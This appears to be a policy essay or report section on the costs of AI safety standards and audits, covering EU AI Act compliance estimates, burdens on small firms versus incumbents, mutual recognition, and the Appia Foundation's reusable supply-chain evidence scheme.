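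SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would certify auditors as well as write rules, so the three developers would have a say in who may audit them. A separate board with government approval would be safer, especially if it could also assign the auditors. But random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, and there are few organisations like METR and Apollo. If each frontier developer hires several of them, the board may struggle to find one with no recent contract with the company being audited.

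## What standards cost to implement and who bears it

When assessors are scarce, they can charge high fees, but those fees are only part of what a company pays to follow a standard. Before an assessor arrives, the company has to read the standard, change its practices and collect evidence that it has done so. It repeats part of this work for each new edition, and it loses sales if an assessment delays a release. Some companies also send staff to the committee that writes the standard.

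| Cost | Process-level standard | Object-level standard |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in drafting | Per firm, optional | Per firm, optional |
| Reading the text | Per firm, again for each edition | Per firm, again for each edition |
| Changing practice | Per firm: new roles, procedures and training | Per model: new safeguards or retraining |
| Producing evidence | Mostly per firm, with some records for each release | Per release: test runs and results |
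| Paying assessors | Per firm, usually every year | Per model or per release |
| Adapting to a revision | Per firm: revised procedures | Per model still on sale: repeated tests |
| Delay | Small, unless someone must approve each release | Per release |

Suppose a process-level standard costs a developer $1 million a year, however many models it releases, and an object-level standard costs $100,000 per release. A start-up with one release a year would pay ten times as much for the process-level standard as for the object-level one, while a developer that releases a model every six weeks would pay almost the same for each. Process-level standards therefore tend to be a greater burden on small companies, although large companies also have higher training costs because they have more staff.

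Helping to draft a standard is optional but expensive. The ITU puts committee work at up to 80 hours a week, which is equivalent to two full-time jobs, or $400,000 a year at an illustrative salary of $200,000. A small company that doesn't take part saves this money but may later have to rebuild its procedures to meet a standard that suits its rivals.

The cost of changing practice is the hardest to estimate, because a company might have made some of the changes anyway. Some changes pay for themselves. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour et al., 2023), a workshop report on standards in older industries, describes how property developers adopted LEED, a voluntary standard for green buildings, partly because efficient buildings save money over time. Better records might similarly help an AI company's engineers find faults.

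### Estimates for the EU AI Act

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2022) estimated what the AI Act would cost companies, to inform the Commission's impact assessment. The researchers did the work in late 2020, before the Commission had published its proposal. CEPS, the Brussels research institute that led the study, gives the main figures in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). A company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Setup and five years of maintenance would together cost €550,000 to €690,000.

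The study also estimated that compliance could add 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk AI system. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS objected that the Center had apparently applied the 17 percent to all AI investment, while the study assumed that only a tenth of systems would be high-risk. Applying it to a tenth of the investment gives about €3 billion. Even that is too high where companies already do some of what the Act requires, because the 17 percent is for a company that does none of it.

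The two sides also disagreed about small firms. The Center estimated that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000 if the business needed a quality management system. CEPS suspected the Center had added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said the impact assessment left out quality management systems because most companies making AI already had them. Leaving them out is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, which needs such a system anyway. The Center's figure is more accurate for a start-up selling its first product, although the start-up would not have to pay most of that cost again for a second product.

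Higher figures are still being cited. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article against the Act, repeats the disputed total in its headline. It estimates that a company with 50 workers would pay €320,000 to €600,000 initially, then up to €150,000 a year.

A more basic weakness of the 2021 estimates is that they predate the standards. Companies can now read EN 18286, the European standard on quality management systems, and estimate what following it would require. But the duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027, so most of the evidence on actual spending doesn't exist yet.

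### Estimates for large models

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, estimated compliance costs for developers of general-purpose models, using public information, interviews and prices from other regulated industries. It based its estimates on the strictest text then under negotiation, a European Parliament draft from June 2023.

| | Model trained with 10²⁴ operations | Model trained with 10²⁶ operations |
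|---|---|---|
| Total investment | €61 million | €1,993 million |
| Extra internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

For the smaller model, the internal figure covers five extra people for three months at San Francisco salaries. The Future Society assumed that this work takes a third longer each time training computation grows tenfold. Investment grows much faster, so the cost of this work falls as a share of investment.

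Some of the study's assumptions exaggerate the cost, such as allowing for a second external evaluation after a failed first one. But the low percentages depend heavily on charging each model the full price of the chips and other hardware, even though a company can reuse them. For GPT-4, the study estimated an investment of €457 million, of which €413 million was hardware, and a compliance share of 0.22 percent. If the hardware cost were split across five models, that share would rise to about 0.8 percent, which is still small. The Future Society used the findings to argue for stricter rules.

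The Future Society's calculation also assumed external evaluations that were modest by current standards. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years of work. At the highest salary in the calculation, that would cost about €850,000 before overheads. The actual price may be quite different, but this illustrative figure is twice what the calculation allowed for external evaluation of the largest model, and it would pay for an assessment of only four claims.

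ISO/IEC 42001 certification has no standard price because certification bodies usually quote each client separately. Medical device audits are a rough guide. Narayanan and colleagues reported in 2023 that BSI charged about $280 an hour to audit a manufacturer's quality management and about $480 an hour to review technical documents. At the lower rate, an AI audit that took 20 eight-hour days would cost $44,800. A company setting up its first management system would probably spend several times as much on its own staff. Assessors who can judge the product itself seem to cost more than those who check procedures, and people who understand frontier models would likely cost more than either.

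For the largest companies, delaying a release could cost more than all of this. Suppose a new model would raise the sales of a company with $65 billion in annual revenue by 5 percent. Waiting 30 days to release it would cost about $270 million in sales, and waiting 90 days about $800 million. The loss would be smaller if customers waited for the model or if the assessment overlapped with the developer's own tests. Still, a frontier developer has much more reason to argue about the length of a review than about the assessor's fee.

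### Small companies and incumbents

Suppose a standard costs every developer $2 million a year. For a firm with $10 million in revenue, this is 20 percent of revenue, and for one with $65 billion, it is about 0.003 percent. If the small firm has a profit margin of 10 percent, the standard turns a profit of $1 million into a loss of $1 million. To recover the cost from 10,000 customers, it would have to charge each $200 more a year. The large firm could recover it from 100 million customers at two cents each.

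A large developer would pay more, because it has more models, staff and buildings to assess. But even a hundred times the cost, $200 million, would be 0.3 percent of its revenue. It may also do much of the required work already, especially if the committee based the standard on its safety framework. The claim that standards protect incumbents, the companies already in the market, therefore has some merit.

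Compliance costs are a less serious barrier for newcomers at the frontier than for firms that build products on other companies' models, since those firms can start with very little money. On The Future Society's figures, a newcomer needs about €2 billion to build a model with 10²⁶ operations, and investors who provide that much won't be put off by another €1.4 million in compliance costs.

A threshold can exempt many of these firms. ARI's proposal, for example, covers only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training. For these developers, $2 million is at most 2 percent of annual training spending, even if they have hardly any revenue yet.

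Spending is only a rough guide to danger, however. As training methods improve, a company that spends $20 million may be able to build a model that helps people make nerve agents, and ARI's threshold would exempt it. Hassabis's proposal would select models by their benchmark scores instead. That would cover the cheap but dangerous model, but its developer would then bear the same fixed costs as a frontier company. A standards body could avoid this by selecting models by capability and charging developers according to revenue, so that large companies or taxpayers covered most of the cost of assessing small companies.

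A legal exemption doesn't always spare a small firm the cost of certification, because a customer such as a bank may refuse to buy from any supplier without a certificate. The firm then has to pay for certification or lose the customer.

### Guides, advice and mutual recognition

The how-to guides that O'Keefe and colleagues suggested are one way to cut costs. A developer that reads the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for auditors before its first audit can keep the right records from the start instead of paying consultants to reconstruct them.

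A guide can also narrow a standard. Suppose a standard requires that no single employee be able to copy the weights, and the guide gives two-person approval as an example. Companies will adopt the example, assessors will come to expect it, and a developer with a better method will have to explain why it is different. A performance requirement has then become a design requirement without any committee voting for the change. Guides with several examples would reduce this risk.

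Governments can also help companies directly. Narayanan and colleagues describe how the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has one group of staff to explain the rules and another to inspect workplaces and impose fines. In the 2022 fiscal year, the first group carried out more than 6,200 outreach activities. State governments also offer smaller businesses free visits from consultants, who don't report violations to inspectors. Enforcement inspections stop until the consultation ends, and the business must correct the problems by then.

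Narayanan and colleagues want Congress to try a similar office for AI in the Department of Commerce. It would be especially useful to small firms that don't know which rules apply to them, and less so to frontier developers, which can afford their own advice. But a promise of confidentiality is harder to defend if a consultant finds that a publicly released model gives instructions for making a chemical weapon. A pause in inspections could also let a company keep selling a dangerous system while it worked on a fix. The office would therefore need an exception for imminent danger.

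Mutual recognition, in which countries accept one another's assessments, saves the most money for companies that sell abroad. A developer that needs a $200,000 assessment in each of ten countries pays $2 million, but only $200,000 if all ten accept the first result. OpenAI wants national institutions to recognise trusted evidence from one another.

The saving from mutual recognition also gives companies a reason to choose the country with the most lenient assessors. The countries that run the Common Criteria limited this risk in 2014 by agreeing to accept one another's certificates generally only up to the second of seven levels, unless they have jointly agreed the detailed requirements for that kind of product. Countries could similarly accept foreign audits of an AI developer's paperwork but keep the right to repeat weapons-related tests.

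### Appia's reusable evidence

The Appia Foundation wants companies to share evidence along the supply chain as well as across borders. The Linux Foundation launched it on June 17 with 13 founding members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens (Linux Foundation, 2026). Appia belongs to the Joint Development Foundation, which Cihon had suggested as a home for an AI safety body.

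Appia is writing specifications that turn existing standards and laws into criteria an assessor can check. One layer of the specifications states the requirements, and the other states how to assess them. A company uses only the modules for its own role and the parts it controls. Companies further down the chain can rely on results a supplier has already established, which Appia calls "evidence pass-through". Nemko Digital (2026), a founding member of Appia that sells assessments, listed August 2026 as the date for detailed specifications.

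Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool that passes through four organisations. The division of work below is hypothetical, but it follows Appia's principle that each party demonstrates what it controls:

1. A developer trains the language model. It tests whether the model gives the same rating to two applications that differ only in the applicant's name.
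2. A second company adapts the model to recruitment. It tests whether the ratings reflect skills that matter for the job.
3. A contractor connects the tool to an employer's personnel system. It shows that complete applications reach the model and that the system records every rating.
4. The employer's own staff configure the tool. They show that they chose lawful criteria and that a person reviews rejections.

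Suppose the first test costs $100,000 and 1,000 employers use tools based on the model. If every employer paid for its own test, the total would be $100 million. With pass-through, the developer pays $100,000 once and can recover it by charging each employer $100.

This moves costs to the supplier that can spread them most widely, which suits companies that sell access to their models. A developer that gives its model away has no customers to charge, and if it can't pay for the evidence, employers may choose a paid model that comes with a complete file. A scheme meant to reduce costs would then favour the largest suppliers.

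The Appia Foundation promises to publish its specifications for free, though a company may need to buy the ISO standards they refer to. Appia says that meeting its specifications doesn't prove compliance with the law, so a company might have to pay for a further assessment if a regulator doesn't accept Appia's criteria. Appia hasn't decided whether to develop its own certification schemes.

Clubic objects that companies subject to the AI Act are writing the criteria for checking compliance with it. Appia plans an advisory board with members from universities, governments and civil society, but its member companies write the specifications. These companies have a legitimate interest in avoiding repeated tests, but also an interest in making the first one easy to pass.

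### When the supplier's evidence is wrong

Suppose the developer tested its model only with job applications in English, and the model rates foreign names lower in French applications. The second company doesn't repeat the test because it has the developer's result. The contractor checks only the connection. An employer in Lyon sees only its own rejected applicants, who are too few to reveal a pattern. The fault affects every French-language tool built on the model, while a mistake by one employer's staff would affect only that employer.

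Separate tests are wasteful, but they give people more chances to notice a problem. If 1,000 employers each ran an independent test with a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem, there would be a more than 99.99 percent chance that at least one test would reveal it. Real tests would be less independent, since many employers would buy the same one. With pass-through, there may be only one test, and if it is faulty, the problem could go unnoticed.

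Correct evidence can also stop applying when a model changes. If the second company trains the model further on an employer's past decisions, and managers there preferred men, the developer's results no longer describe the model in use. Writing for the insurer among Appia's founders, Dawson (2026) notes in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* that AI systems can change after deployment and behave differently from one use to another. This matters to an insurer because one faulty result could bring claims from hundreds of customers at once.

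The tool can fail even if every part passes its own check. The contractor's software might shorten long applications to save money, so the model never sees the last page of an experienced applicant's work history. The contractor's check might miss this if it used only short applications, and the developer's name test would not cover it.

Reuse can still make sense despite these problems, but the evidence should come with stated limits, including the model version and the languages tested. The supplier also needs a list of everyone relying on the result, so that it can warn them if someone later finds a fault. Someone should also test the finished tool. If 50 companies adapt the model for recruitment and each spends $10,000 on such a test, the total is $500,000, far below the $100 million that separate testing by every employer would cost.
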